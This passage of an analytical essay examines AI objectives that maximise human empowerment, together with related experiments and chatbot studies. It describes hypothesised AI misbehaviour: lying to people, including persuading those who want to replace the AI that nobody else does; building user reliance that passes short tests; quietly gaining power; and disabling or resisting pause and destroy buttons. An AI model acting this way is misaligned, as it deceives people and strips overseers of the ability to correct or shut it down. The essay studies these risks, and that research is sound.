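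A woman who accepts a job and withdraws the next morning may have learned something about what she wants, but a model that gives her a fixed goal will treat one decision as an error. Heitzig and Potham's model also includes habits. If a man visits his mother every Sunday whatever else he is trying to achieve, the visits can lower his score for his other goals, and the AI would gain by weakening the habit.

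If the AI estimated people's rationality from their behaviour, it could raise its score by making them easier to satisfy. A man who wants only to gamble and always finds a casino looks perfectly rational. If the AI assumed that he would be just as good at becoming a doctor, his score would rise for goals he had never attempted. Heitzig and Potham don't discuss this case, but it follows from their formula when the estimate is this crude.

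One fix is to calculate the score with the rationality each person had before the AI intervened. The AI would then gain nothing by drugging anyone, but it would get no credit for the extra skill people gain from sleep or education. Heitzig and Potham hope that their AI would teach people useful skills, which this fix would not reward. The AI could instead get credit only for changes that people ask for, though it may be able to influence what they ask for.

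### Turning twitches into landslides

Whether a man scratches his left ear or his right usually makes no difference to the world by evening, so the choice adds nothing to his empowerment over the day. An AI could raise his empowerment by carving a mountain into one shape if he scratches his left ear and another if he scratches his right. The effect would have to be large or lasting, because random disturbances would wipe out a small one before evening.

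Ten fingers, each raised or lowered, make 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits. A person who made one such gesture every second for an hour would have 36,000 bits of empowerment if the AI gave each sequence its own lasting result. Choosing among a thousand careers gives about 10 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment could therefore use most of the world's resources to record people's small movements, and people might become afraid to move. This is an inference from the formula, and it extends the case of the useless switchboard.

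Goal-attainment power avoids the problem if the list of goals leaves out the shapes of mountains. The problem returns if every possible state of the world is a goal, an option that Heitzig and Potham consider partly because somebody could manipulate a list. Each step at which a person can reliably choose which of $k$ branches the world takes would then add about $\log_2 k$ bits, ignoring discounting. Ten finger gestures would add 100 bits. Counting every state would prevent anyone from padding the list, but it would give the AI a reason to add new states to the world to raise the score.

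A list based on what people actually want works better. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving one from large language models, which have learned about common human goals from text. Such a list would probably leave out goals like having a mountain record one's twitches, since few people have ever written that they want this. But the list would not be neutral about what matters, and if engineers kept updating it from new writing, the AI could raise its score by influencing what people wrote.

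### Private worlds

Other people are one of the main reasons we fail to get what we want. Suppose two people disagree about whether to build a house in a field, and a coin toss decides. Each has a one-half chance of getting either result, so with a reliability preference of 2, each person's score is $-1$ bit. If the AI moves each of them into a private simulation with its own field, each can choose a house or grass and be certain of getting it, and each person's score rises to 1 bit.

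An AI could do the same for everyone. Each person would live alone, surrounded by characters the AI had invented, and every wish would come true. The science-fiction novella *Friendship Is Optimal* describes something similar, in which a superintelligence uploads people and creates a circle of friends for each of them. Nobody in such a world could affect anyone outside their own simulation or change the decision to keep the simulations running.

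Whether the score would rise depends on what counts as a house. Klyubin and colleagues measured what an agent's own sensors would register, so a perfect simulation would score the same as the real thing. Heitzig and Potham's goals are about the state of the world, so their AI could distinguish a simulated house from a real one. But their measure counts all goals equally, so enough simulated goals can make up for the loss of real ones. Someone who exchanged 100 real goals for a million simulated ones would go from 6.6 bits to 19.9, if all of those goals were on the list.

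Defenders of the idea hope that people could leave their simulations whenever they liked. That freedom would help the first person who leaves less than the last, because a woman who leaves to start a choir can't do so if everyone else is still inside. Scoring what groups can achieve together, which Heitzig and Potham mention as an option, would count this loss. But it would keep people in a shared world only if joint goals counted enough to outweigh all the private ones, and no axiom determines how much they count.

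### Options that people stop using

People can also keep all their options in the real world and let an AI choose among them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an AI that can only give advice, which seems safe because people are free to ignore it. In one example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later has the same goals but can't find the way without it.

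In Oberman's model, reliance $\varepsilon$ is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round, it becomes

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. With $\eta = 0.01$ and no fading, someone who starts at zero follows 1% of the advice after one such message and just under 2% after two.

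The AI's reward is the user's approval. A straightforward answer builds no reliance. A message that flatters the user or makes them more dependent gets 0.1 less approval in that round, but a user who relies on the AI more will rate its later messages more highly. The first such message adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. Whether it increases the AI's total reward depends on how long the relationship lasts and on the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much later rounds count.

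| Discount factor per round | Final reliance if the relationship never ends | Longest session in which building reliance never pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | No limit |
| 0.95 | 47% | 15 rounds |
| 0.99 | 90% | 11 rounds |

Oberman gives the 15-round limit, and the other figures follow from his formulas. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first reliance-building message lowers the AI's reward by 0.1, then adds back 0.097 over a 15-round session or 0.102 over 16 rounds. The same AI with the same reward would therefore behave well in a short test but build reliance in a slightly longer conversation. In Oberman's example, a user left alone would always do a hard task they value, but the AI always recommends an easier one. At 47% reliance, the user does the task they value only about half the time.

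This AI seeks approval, so the result doesn't directly show that an agency maximiser would build reliance. But an agency maximiser has its own reason to steer people, because its score rises when they keep their savings and put off irreversible choices. Steering them would not lower their empowerment, since they could still do everything they could do before. It might lower their goal-attainment power, depending on the AI's model of the person. Suppose Jill has four careers to choose from, the AI recommends engineering, and she follows its advice half the time whatever she wants. Her power falls from 2 bits to 0.81 if the model includes this deference, but stays at 2 bits if the model assumes that she would ignore the advice whenever she wanted another career.

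Oberman tests several safeguards. Checking the AI once, before people start using it, fails because his check compares each message's effect on behaviour with the user's current reliance. No message can shift behaviour by more than that, so every message passes while reliance grows. A permanent cap on reliance limits how much control people can lose, but with a cap of 5% and $\gamma = 0.9$, the guarantee still allows a loss of half the value the person could have secured. Wiping the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, but also removes the benefits of a long memory. Neither the cap nor the wipe reverses decisions that people have already made on the AI's advice.

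The model leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skills they no longer practise. For example, a driver who has lost their sense of direction doesn't recover it when the assistant's memory of them is erased. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make better plans of their own, so it may exaggerate the harm to them.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making their AI assume that it might stop working. Suppose people who depend on the AI completely have 10 bits of power while it works and none if it fails. If they keep up their skills, they have 8 bits while it works and 6 if it fails. Comparing the penalties at a single moment, with the other parameters set to 1, the AI prefers them to keep their skills once the assumed chance of failure exceeds about 0.3%. Even a small assumed risk therefore gives the AI a strong incentive to preserve people's skills. This protects people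 if the AI stops working, but does much less to protect them from its influence while it works.

### Useful lies

What people can achieve often depends on what they believe about each other. Suppose two neighbours could build a bridge, but each will bring timber only if they expect the other to. Each can reach two goals without the bridge and eight with it. If the AI falsely tells each of them that the other has agreed, both bring timber, and each neighbour's power rises from 1 bit to 3.

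Heitzig and Potham suspect, but have not formally analysed, that their AI might give people false beliefs about each other if true beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals. This follows naturally from their formula, in which people's expectations affect how they act but need not be true.

The lie about the bridge does little harm because telling it makes it true, but other lies would stay false. Suppose a tenth of a town evades its taxes, and many more people would if they knew. The AI could keep the schools open by hiding the evasion. But the townspeople could not then decide to enforce the law better, because they wouldn't know anyone was breaking it. An AI that expected people to lose power if they replaced it could also convince everyone who wanted to replace it that nobody else did.

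To fix this, Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI's model predicts. They think this would also encourage the AI to share its model. But the AI would still lie whenever the gain exceeded the penalty. Suppose everyone in the town believes that 99% of people pay, when 90% do. By a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, the error is about 0.21 bits. If each bit of error lowered the score by one bit, the AI could still raise its score with any lie of this size that gained more than 0.21 bits.

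The lie about the bridge could escape the penalty, because the AI predicts that both neighbours will come and both neighbours believe this too. Lies about anything other than people's behaviour, such as the AI's own abilities, could also escape it. A ban on deception would be stronger than a penalty, but engineers would have to decide whether it covered true statements meant to mislead.

### Flattering models and pictures of people

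The AI calculates its score from its own model of the world, so an error in the model can raise the score. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training, or in the choice of detail and goals, could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models. They worry most about the model of human behaviour. For example, an AI might give people control of a power station through a panel of a thousand buttons because its model wrongly predicted that they would understand the panel.

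An AI that plans with an accurate model has no obvious reason to switch to one that overrates people, since it can foresee that the switch would not give them any more power. The danger is greater during training. If two models fit the evidence equally well, but one puts the diner's rationality at 4 and the other at 2, a training process that rewards high scores will favour the first.

Engineers could train the model separately and reward it only for accurate predictions. This should work for what people actually do, but the score also depends on what they would do if they had other goals. Nobody can observe how well a contented farmer would have done as a surgeon, so any number of tests on real behaviour could miss errors that overstate it.

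The list of people in the model raises a similar problem. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over who counts as human, but don't say how an AI might exploit them. Identifying the agents in a physical description of the world is an unsolved problem. If the AI recognised people by their appearance or behaviour, it might fill the world with figures that only looked as if they were making choices. An AI that maximised the sum of everyone's power could raise its score without limit by making more of these figures.

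Heitzig and Potham's formula scores larger populations lower, so the AI could raise the score by leaving people out, and would raise it most by leaving out those who most need help. Suppose a hundred people have 10 bits each and one person in a coma has none. With inequality aversion of 1, the combined score is about $-0.1$ bits. If the AI stops recognising the person in the coma as human, the score rises to 3.4 bits.

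Engineers could give the AI a fixed list of names, which would keep today's patients on it. Someone would still have to add newborn children and decide whether an uploaded copy that talks like a man who has died is the same man as the one on the list. The AI should have no influence over those decisions, but it may be the only one able to examine the copy.

### An AI that gains power faster than people do

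An AI could honestly raise everyone's score and still end up in complete control. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that does research and tells people what it finds. Some of the findings may be too difficult for people to understand, so the AI gains more power from them than people do. The formula counts only human power, so the AI's larger gain doesn't affect the score. They call this "inadvertent power seeking" and offer it, too, as a hypothesis.

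Suppose each discovery gives people 1 bit of power and the AI 3 bits. After ten discoveries, people can reach about a thousand times as many goals, while the AI can reach about a billion times as many. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem if human power is also growing. It may not be, as long as people and the AI have compatible goals. If they come into conflict, relative power matters more. A chess player who improves every year can still lose to an opponent who improves faster.

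The score would barely fall if people lost their most important options. If a person can reliably reach a million goals, and one of them is stopping the AI, losing that goal lowers their power by about a millionth of a bit. A single useful invention would more than make up for it. Heitzig and Potham prove a related result in a toy model, where the AI usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed.

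The obvious fix is to subtract some fraction of the AI's power from the score. If the fraction is a half, the AI would reject each of these discoveries, even a cure for cancer, because $1 - 1.5$ is negative. If the fraction is a fifth, it would accept them all, and the gap would keep growing. The AI might also avoid the penalty by building a second AI that the formula didn't cover and letting it hold the power.

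Heitzig and Potham's other safeguard is more promising. The AI assumes that it could become corrupted and start trying to minimise human power. This gives it a reason to avoid acquiring power that a hostile version of itself could use, and to leave people able to defend themselves. Engineers would have to choose how high a risk of corruption the AI assumes. If the risk is set too low, the AI may accept almost any amount of power, and if it is set too high, the AI may refuse many useful tasks. The AI's model must also correctly predict what a hostile superintelligence could do, and nobody could safely test those predictions.

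## What do tests on existing AI systems show?

Nobody can safely test how a superintelligence would affect human agency, but researchers have tested much weaker systems. Some researchers trained AI assistants to increase a person's empowerment and checked whether the person did better. Others examined how ordinary chatbots treat their users.

### Clearing a path

The first experiment in *AvE* placed a simulated person on a grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy for the person to move. An assistant could move the blocks but did not know which square the person wanted to reach. One version tried to guess the goal from the person's movements. It succeeded in all 100 trials when it had to choose between two possible goals, one of which was right, but in only half when it treated every square as a possible goal. Sometimes it put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited next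 to the block, which gave the assistant no further clues.

Another version raised the person's empowerment without guessing their goal. It always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the assistant guessed between two candidate goals. *AvE* concludes that empowerment is not the best method when an assistant can infer goals accurately. A superintelligence would presumably be good at inferring goals, so the case for giving it this objective has to rest mainly on other reasons.

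The second experiment used the spacecraft landing game, with 20 human players. The copilot could see a player's recent inputs but not the landing site. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so the copilot simulated ten random flights from the craft's current position and earned a bonus according to how widely their end points varied. A small bonus raised the share of successful landings from 17% to 33%. Players also rated their control over the craft higher, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of survey questions. Players' comments suggested that the craft was steadier but that they had less control over its sideways thrusters, so the copilot helped them land partly by taking away some of their steering.

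The substitute measure did badly in more complicated settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) added more blocks to the grid, and the *AvE* assistant did worse than one that moved at random. Their own assistant learns to predict the future both with and without knowing the person's latest action. If knowing the action raises the predicted chance of what later happened from 10% to 40%, a factor of four, the action carried $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information about the future. The assistant's reward is this number of bits, and the rewards add up over time to an estimate of effective empowerment.

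The new assistant was tested in *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, it scored 91, one that acted at random scored 69, one that tried to infer the other cook's goals scored 39, and the *AvE* assistant scored 5. The other cook was a program trained to imitate people, so the result doesn't show how real people would respond.

Myers and colleagues also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average level of success, provided the AI looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. Real people are indifferent to nearly all the states a superintelligence could create, so the guarantee doesn't cover cases like the useless switchboard. The experiments also had only one person to help, and Yang and colleagues found that helping one person can disempower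 a bystander.

### Stopping where the person has a choice

Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that contains one wrong guess, and the programmer who accepts it has to find and fix the mistake. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write the predictable parts and then stop. Their method, Empower, learns from finished text and needs no ratings from users.

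Empower cuts a program at a random point. A language model reads everything before the cut and estimates how likely the text after it was, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of the whole stretch, which shrinks as the stretch gets longer. Empower keeps the longest stretch whose probability is above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that much:

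$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\}.$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model's estimate, and the threshold is $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose the model gives each token a 90% probability. In simulated tests, Ellis and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.32, a threshold of about 80%, so the assistant would learn to write two tokens and then hand control back. In the study with real people, they set $\eta$ to 4, a threshold of 6.25%, which would allow 26 tokens.

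The reasoning is that predictable text carries little information about the future, so people have little effective empowerment while typing it and lose little by handing it over. But a predictable decision can still be important. A doctor may nearly always prescribe the standard drug, yet her most important decision may be to prescribe a different one. A programmer's choice of variable name, by contrast, may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does.

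If a superintelligence followed this rule, it would leave people very little to do. The better an AI predicts, the longer it can write before the probability falls below the threshold, and an AI that could predict a whole program would write all of it. Ellis and colleagues deliberately kept the model that estimated the probabilities from seeing the problem each program was meant to solve. An AI that knew the problem could predict more of the program. The assistant leaves decisions to people largely because it can't predict them, and a superintelligence could predict far more of them.

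### Did people have more agency, or just a better assistant?

Eighteen people took part in the study. Each worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was a small language model trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens.

Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. If people had no real preference, 14 or more would choose it by chance about 1.5% of the time (the reported p-value is 0.015). Because the sample is small, the share among programmers in general could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 94%. Eleven participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but chance could easily explain that result.

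Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's. Empower's rate was 31% higher, but participants still rejected more than nine suggestions in ten. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per participant compared with 333, so participants accepted on average about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant.

The ICML 2026 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* interprets the preference as a liking for an assistant that does the easy tasks and leaves people the interesting work. That may be right, but Empower's suggestions were also about half as long (44 characters against 82), and people may dislike reading long suggestions. In the simulated tests, an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens had nearly the same acceptance rate as Empower for two of the three models. But the simulated partner solved fewer problems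 with that assistant than with Empower, so Empower did more than keep its suggestions short.

Neither preference nor acceptance measures agency. A programmer who accepts every suggestion without reading it has an acceptance rate of 100% but has stopped making decisions. Ellis and colleagues also note that people sometimes accept code that looks good but contains a bug. The tasks were also contest problems, where the aim is already set. A better test would let people choose what to build, then check whether the result matched what they wanted, especially when they wanted something unusual.

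The training text has a similar limitation, because another language model, Gemma, wrote the 4,138 programs that stood in for human work. The assistant learned what is predictable about a language model's code, which may differ from what is predictable about a person's.

### Six habits of chatbots

Other researchers test chatbots that were not trained to empower people. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) defined agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future by acting, and chose six behaviours that they think support it. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and 25 chatbots answered all 3,000.

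| Behaviour | What the test looks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | The user leaves out something crucial, and the chatbot asks about it | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | The user has an odd value, and the chatbot respects it | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | The user's message contains a false claim, and the chatbot points it out | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | The user asks the chatbot to make a major life decision, and it leaves the decision to them | 39% |
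| Encourage learning | The user wants help to work something out, and the chatbot guides them without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | The user proposes a close personal or professional relationship, and the chatbot explains its limits | 33% |

The odd values are deliberately arbitrary. For example, a user who loves palindromes might prefer a job that pays \$45,054 to one that pays more, and a chatbot that urged them to take the higher salary would lose points. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, scores each answer by starting at 10 points and deducting some for each fault. When a statistics student asks for guidance without a direct explanation, a chatbot loses 7 points for giving the complete solution and 4 for asking no guiding questions.

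No company's chatbots did best on every measure. Anthropic's scored highest overall but lowest on not manipulating users' values, at 25%, compared with 56% for Meta's. Anthropic's were also the most likely to leave important decisions to the user, scoring 60%, compared with 18% for xAI's. xAI's chatbots were the best at correcting misinformation.

More capable models were not consistently better. Twelve older models scored under 10% on asking clarifying questions, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus all scored above 60%. But on social boundaries, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% and its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored only 13%. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the individual scores are out of date. The pattern is still evidence against assuming that more capable models will automatically support human agency better.

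To check the scoring, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate a sample of answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. These results support using o3 as a scorer, but also show that people disagree a great deal about which answers support agency.

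Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target. Every prompt in the test of clarifying questions leaves out crucial information, so a chatbot could score well by always asking a question, even if it would do the same to users who had already explained everything. Some of the behaviours measured also go against what the user requested. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job and gets only questions in return may feel that it has protected her agency or that it has ignored her.

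Tests that use single messages also miss whatever develops during a conversation. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes newer tests that use conversations of several turns. The lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* reports that chatbots in these tests showed helpful behaviour in 69% of evaluations and avoided harmful behaviour in only 53%. Their most common weakness was in supporting users' own learning and agency.

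### A million and a half conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week of December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders don't have.

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince him that the forest is scrubland, pressure him into giving forests less weight than his own values would, or write a public comment for him that misstates his view.

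This definition is closer to autonomy than to the number of things a person can do. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. The mathematical measures leave out whether a person's aims are his own, so an AI could do well on those measures while failing by this definition, or the reverse.

A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. If a chatbot confirms a user's belief in a government plot, that counts as severe potential for false beliefs. A user who hands over moral judgements, or decisions in many areas of life, creates potential for the other two kinds of disempowerment. Claude models did the rating, and more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test because the scale has only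 four levels.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up around 40% of the total. Coding, where Ellis and colleagues tested Empower, is therefore a poor place to look for this kind of harm.

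Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some ended relationships or confronted people as a result. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot wrote, and regretted it because it didn't sound like them. These figures are probably too low, since most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to go back and say so.

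### Does approval track agency?

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment.

When there were signs of actual harm, users who had acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs gave far fewer thumbs up than average, but users who had adopted false beliefs gave more. The first two groups had often expressed regret, whereas most people with false beliefs went on believing them. Approval seems to fall when people notice they have lost something, so it can't reveal losses they don't notice.

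The evidence is not conclusive. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may not be typical. They may also have been rating an answer's warmth more than its influence on them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same message. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer to somebody. People can defer without losing agency, as when a patient follows a good doctor's advice.

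AI companies often train chatbots with a preference model, a system that predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. Training with this model would therefore neither cause nor correct disempowering replies, at least in conversations like these.

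Complaints about a superintelligence would be better evidence than satisfaction with it. If many people said it had pushed them into decisions they regretted, there would be good reason to think it had. If nobody complained, it might have left their agency intact, or it might have pushed them too skilfully for them to notice.

### Losses too slow to see

None of these studies followed people for long enough to see them lose a skill. Suppose a programmer who uses an assistant loses 0.5% of her unaided ability each week. A fifteen-minute session would be too short to reveal this, but after two years she would have lost about 40%. Ellis and colleagues had participants work alone only before they used the assistants, so the study would have missed even a sudden loss. *AvE* varied the order of the two copilots so that changes in the players' own skill would cancel out, which is good practice for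 comparing copilots but removes the information needed to measure skill loss.

The conversation study has the same limit, because privacy rules kept Sharma and colleagues from linking chats from the same user. They couldn't distinguish a man who asks for help with one difficult letter from one who hasn't written a letter himself for a year. They found that potential for disempowerment became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They can't say why, and a change in who gave ratings could explain it.

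Some researchers now test AI systems for behaviour that might lead to such losses. Vector Institute's *When AI helps too much* introduces the Cognitive Atrophy Bench, which tests whether a chatbot that offers mental-health support does the user's thinking for them. Such a test can identify a chatbot that does too much of this, but it can't measure how well users cope alone a year later.

Losing a skill doesn't always reduce agency. Sharma and colleagues point out that a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered if she has satellite navigation. That holds as long as the system works and she can tell when its readings are wrong. People with a superintelligence to advise them would most need the ability to judge its advice, and they could lose that ability without noticing because they would need it to recognise the loss.

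To test directly how an AI assistant affects people's own skills, researchers would have to give it to some people and not to others, take it away after a year or more, and compare what both groups could do. By then, the company that made the assistant would probably have replaced it. The trial also wouldn't show the effect on children who grow up with an AI and never learn a skill, because the adults in the trial would have learned theirs before it began.

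## What would a superintelligence have to do, and leave undone?

A superintelligence that protected human agency would have to help people without making their decisions for them. People would need to be able to predict what it would do and to change the arrangement if it turned out badly. The superintelligence would also need enough power to stop anyone else from taking control of people. Each of these demands is reasonable, but some conflict.

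### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky's suggestion of a world with stable, understandable rules and no meddling gods began with legal precedent. In *Free to Optimize*, he recalls that he once found it absurd for courts to follow old precedents, since later judges ought to know more than earlier ones. He changed his mind when he learned that the usual reason is predictability. If judges decided each case however seemed best at the time, nobody signing a contract could be sure what it would mean in ten years. Predictable law lets people improve their own lives, even if it gives worse results in some cases.

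A superintelligence could apply this idea to much more than law. It might rid the world of crop diseases, for example, and then leave farmers alone. A farmer who planted the wrong crop would have a bad year, but what he learned would still be true the next year. Under the top-up AI, with its \$250 gift, his income would be the same whatever he planted. Yudkowsky treats his suggestion as a minimum standard for any other way of helping people.

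One commenter doubted that the improved rules could be simple. A rule that no child drowns is short in English, but enforcing it requires recognising children and knowing when they are in danger, which may take a mind. People would then be living under an alien intelligence that passed for a law of nature. One reply was that rules only need to seem simple to the people who live under them. We can often predict a judge's complicated reasoning because we reason in similar ways, while most people find the short equations of electromagnetism baffling. This reply works for rules that follow ordinary human judgement, but less well for hard cases, where people disagree about what the rule requires. Yudkowsky concedes that modern law already fails his test, because no one person can know all the regulations.

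The AI would also have to keep preventing some things after it had set up the rules. A second superintelligence could rewrite the rules, so the first would have to stop anyone from building one. It would presumably also stop people from killing everyone else or ruling them forever. These prohibitions could be rules in Yudkowsky's sense if the AI announced them in advance and applied them to everybody. But it is hard to say what else the AI should prevent. If it prevented only human extinction, it would allow a plague that killed a billion people, but if it prevented every serious harm, it would be meddling in people's lives again.

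The people who build the AI may decide by default what it must do and what it must leave undone. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that whichever project builds superintelligence will have to choose its chain of command or constitution. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say when the constitution is unclear or needs changing, so the board could become something like a world government. The essay favours a project run by several countries, or by one country that spreads power widely among its institutions. Either would be better than leaving the decision to one company's directors, but a few people would still be choosing for everyone else.

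### Confirming orders and making promises

Heitzig and Potham derive their AI's behaviour from their measure of human power, not from a list of rules. In the earlier example, where a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and the discount factor is 0.99, the AI asks for one confirmation. It then does the wrong thing only if the person makes the same mistake twice in a row, which lowers the error rate to about 1.2% but raises the average number of steps from one to 2.4.

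A higher error rate doesn't always lead the AI to ask for more confirmations. By the same formula, it asks for none at an error rate of 1%, one at 10%, two at 30%, and none at 49%, because at that rate a confirmation is almost as random as the order. An AI that maximised empowerment would never ask, because that measure doesn't account for human mistakes.

The model assumes that each mistake is a separate slip. But someone who misunderstands the effects of an order will give it and then confirm it. If all mistakes were like this, asking for confirmation would only cause delay, and the person's discounted chance of getting what they wanted would fall from 0.891 to 0.882. Misunderstanding seems the more likely problem with a superintelligence, since its plans may have consequences that the people giving it orders have never thought of. It would have to explain those consequences before asking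 them to confirm.

Heitzig and Potham's AI also makes promises. Suppose a woman wants to plant an orchard, which will need water from a nearby river for decades. The AI doesn't plan to divert the river, but she doesn't know that, so she plants wheat. If the AI promises to leave the river alone, it gives up nothing it planned to do, and she can plant the orchard. Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this for an AI that always takes the best-scoring action. If such an AI can bind itself, it does at least as well by committing to what it would have done anyway as by making any other promise or none.

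The proof covers a single, perfectly rational person, and real people could not read a superintelligence's complete plans. Heitzig and Potham therefore consider a panel with a limited number of buttons, each committing the AI to one way of behaving. The AI would sort the person's possible goals into groups, find the best policy for each group, and label the buttons accordingly. One button might make it a tutor and another a builder. The person could then use a vast range of help, though the AI would decide what went on the panel.

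A promise also needs something to make it binding. No court could hold a superintelligence to a contract, so engineers would have to design an AI that could not break its word. A mistaken promise might then last forever. Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the project that built the first worldwide satellite communications network, started under interim agreements, which helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements began five years later and took four years.

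Forethought adds that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years, which would make sense if AIs could do a century's thinking in a month. An expiry date would also suit the orchard if it left enough time for the trees to pay for themselves. But the right to refuse renewal means little if people can't stop the AI when the date arrives.

### Pausing it and destroying it

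Heitzig and Potham's model of shutdown has two buttons. One pauses the AI until the person presses the button again, and the other permanently destroys the AI. The person has more power when the AI is running, because it helps them. A working button gives them one more option, which adds one bit to their power. At each step, the AI decides which buttons to leave working, taking into account how often the person is likely to press them.

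Pausing the AI deprives the person of its help for a while, so the AI allows it if pauses are rare enough that the extra bit of power is worth more than the lost help. Destroying the AI ends its help forever, so even a small chance of destruction can outweigh the extra bit. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI's discount factor is 0.99. The AI leaves the pause button working if it expects to be paused for less than about one step in eleven. By their approximation, it leaves the destroy button working only if the chance of a press is below about one in 1,100 at each step, even if the person never pauses it.

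These limits seem too generous to the person. The calculation in Heitzig and Potham's appendix makes the penalty for having $y$ bits of power a negative power of $y$, such as $1/y$, but their definition of long-term power makes it $2^{-y}$ when the other parameters are 1. Falling from 100 bits to 90 raises $1/y$ by only a ninth, whereas it makes $2^{-y}$ more than a thousand times as large. If we redo the calculation with the penalty from the definition, the AI leaves the pause button working only if

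$$p < \frac{1}{\gamma_r\,(2^{d}-1)},$$

where $p$ is the share of steps it expects to spend paused, $\gamma_r$ is its discount factor and $d$ is the number of bits its help adds. If its help adds 2 bits, the limit is about one step in three. If it adds 10 bits, as in the example, the limit is about one in 1,000, and at 20 bits it is about one in a million. The limit for the destroy button in the example falls to about one in 400,000. Smaller parameter values would soften these results, but the more useful the AI is, the less willing it is to let people pause it. Heitzig and Potham's conclusion that it will usually allow a pause may therefore hold for a modest assistant and fail for a superintelligence.

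An AI would have a good reason to resist destruction if billions of people relied on it for food and medicine, because destroying it could kill many of them. Heitzig and Potham also note that their AI resists only when this increases human power by their measure, so they are not sure its resistance is undesirable. But people would most need the button if the measure or the AI's model of the world were wrong, and an AI with either fault would still calculate that they were better off without it. As with the right to die, the AI would grant the option mainly to people who were almost certain not to use it. People's right to shut down an AI therefore shouldn't depend on the AI's own score, and a fixed right would be safer.

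One person holding that right could threaten everyone who depended on the AI. Suppose instead that nine public bodies each have a key, any five of them can shut the AI down, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly turning its key in a given year. If their mistakes were independent, a wrongful shutdown would happen in about one year in 1,100. The mistakes would not be independent if all nine took advice from the same AI. Making the AI replaceable would also help, because destruction is so harmful in the model only because it is permanent. If people could start a different AI within a month, destroying the first would be little worse for them than a long pause.

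### Keeping people able to decide

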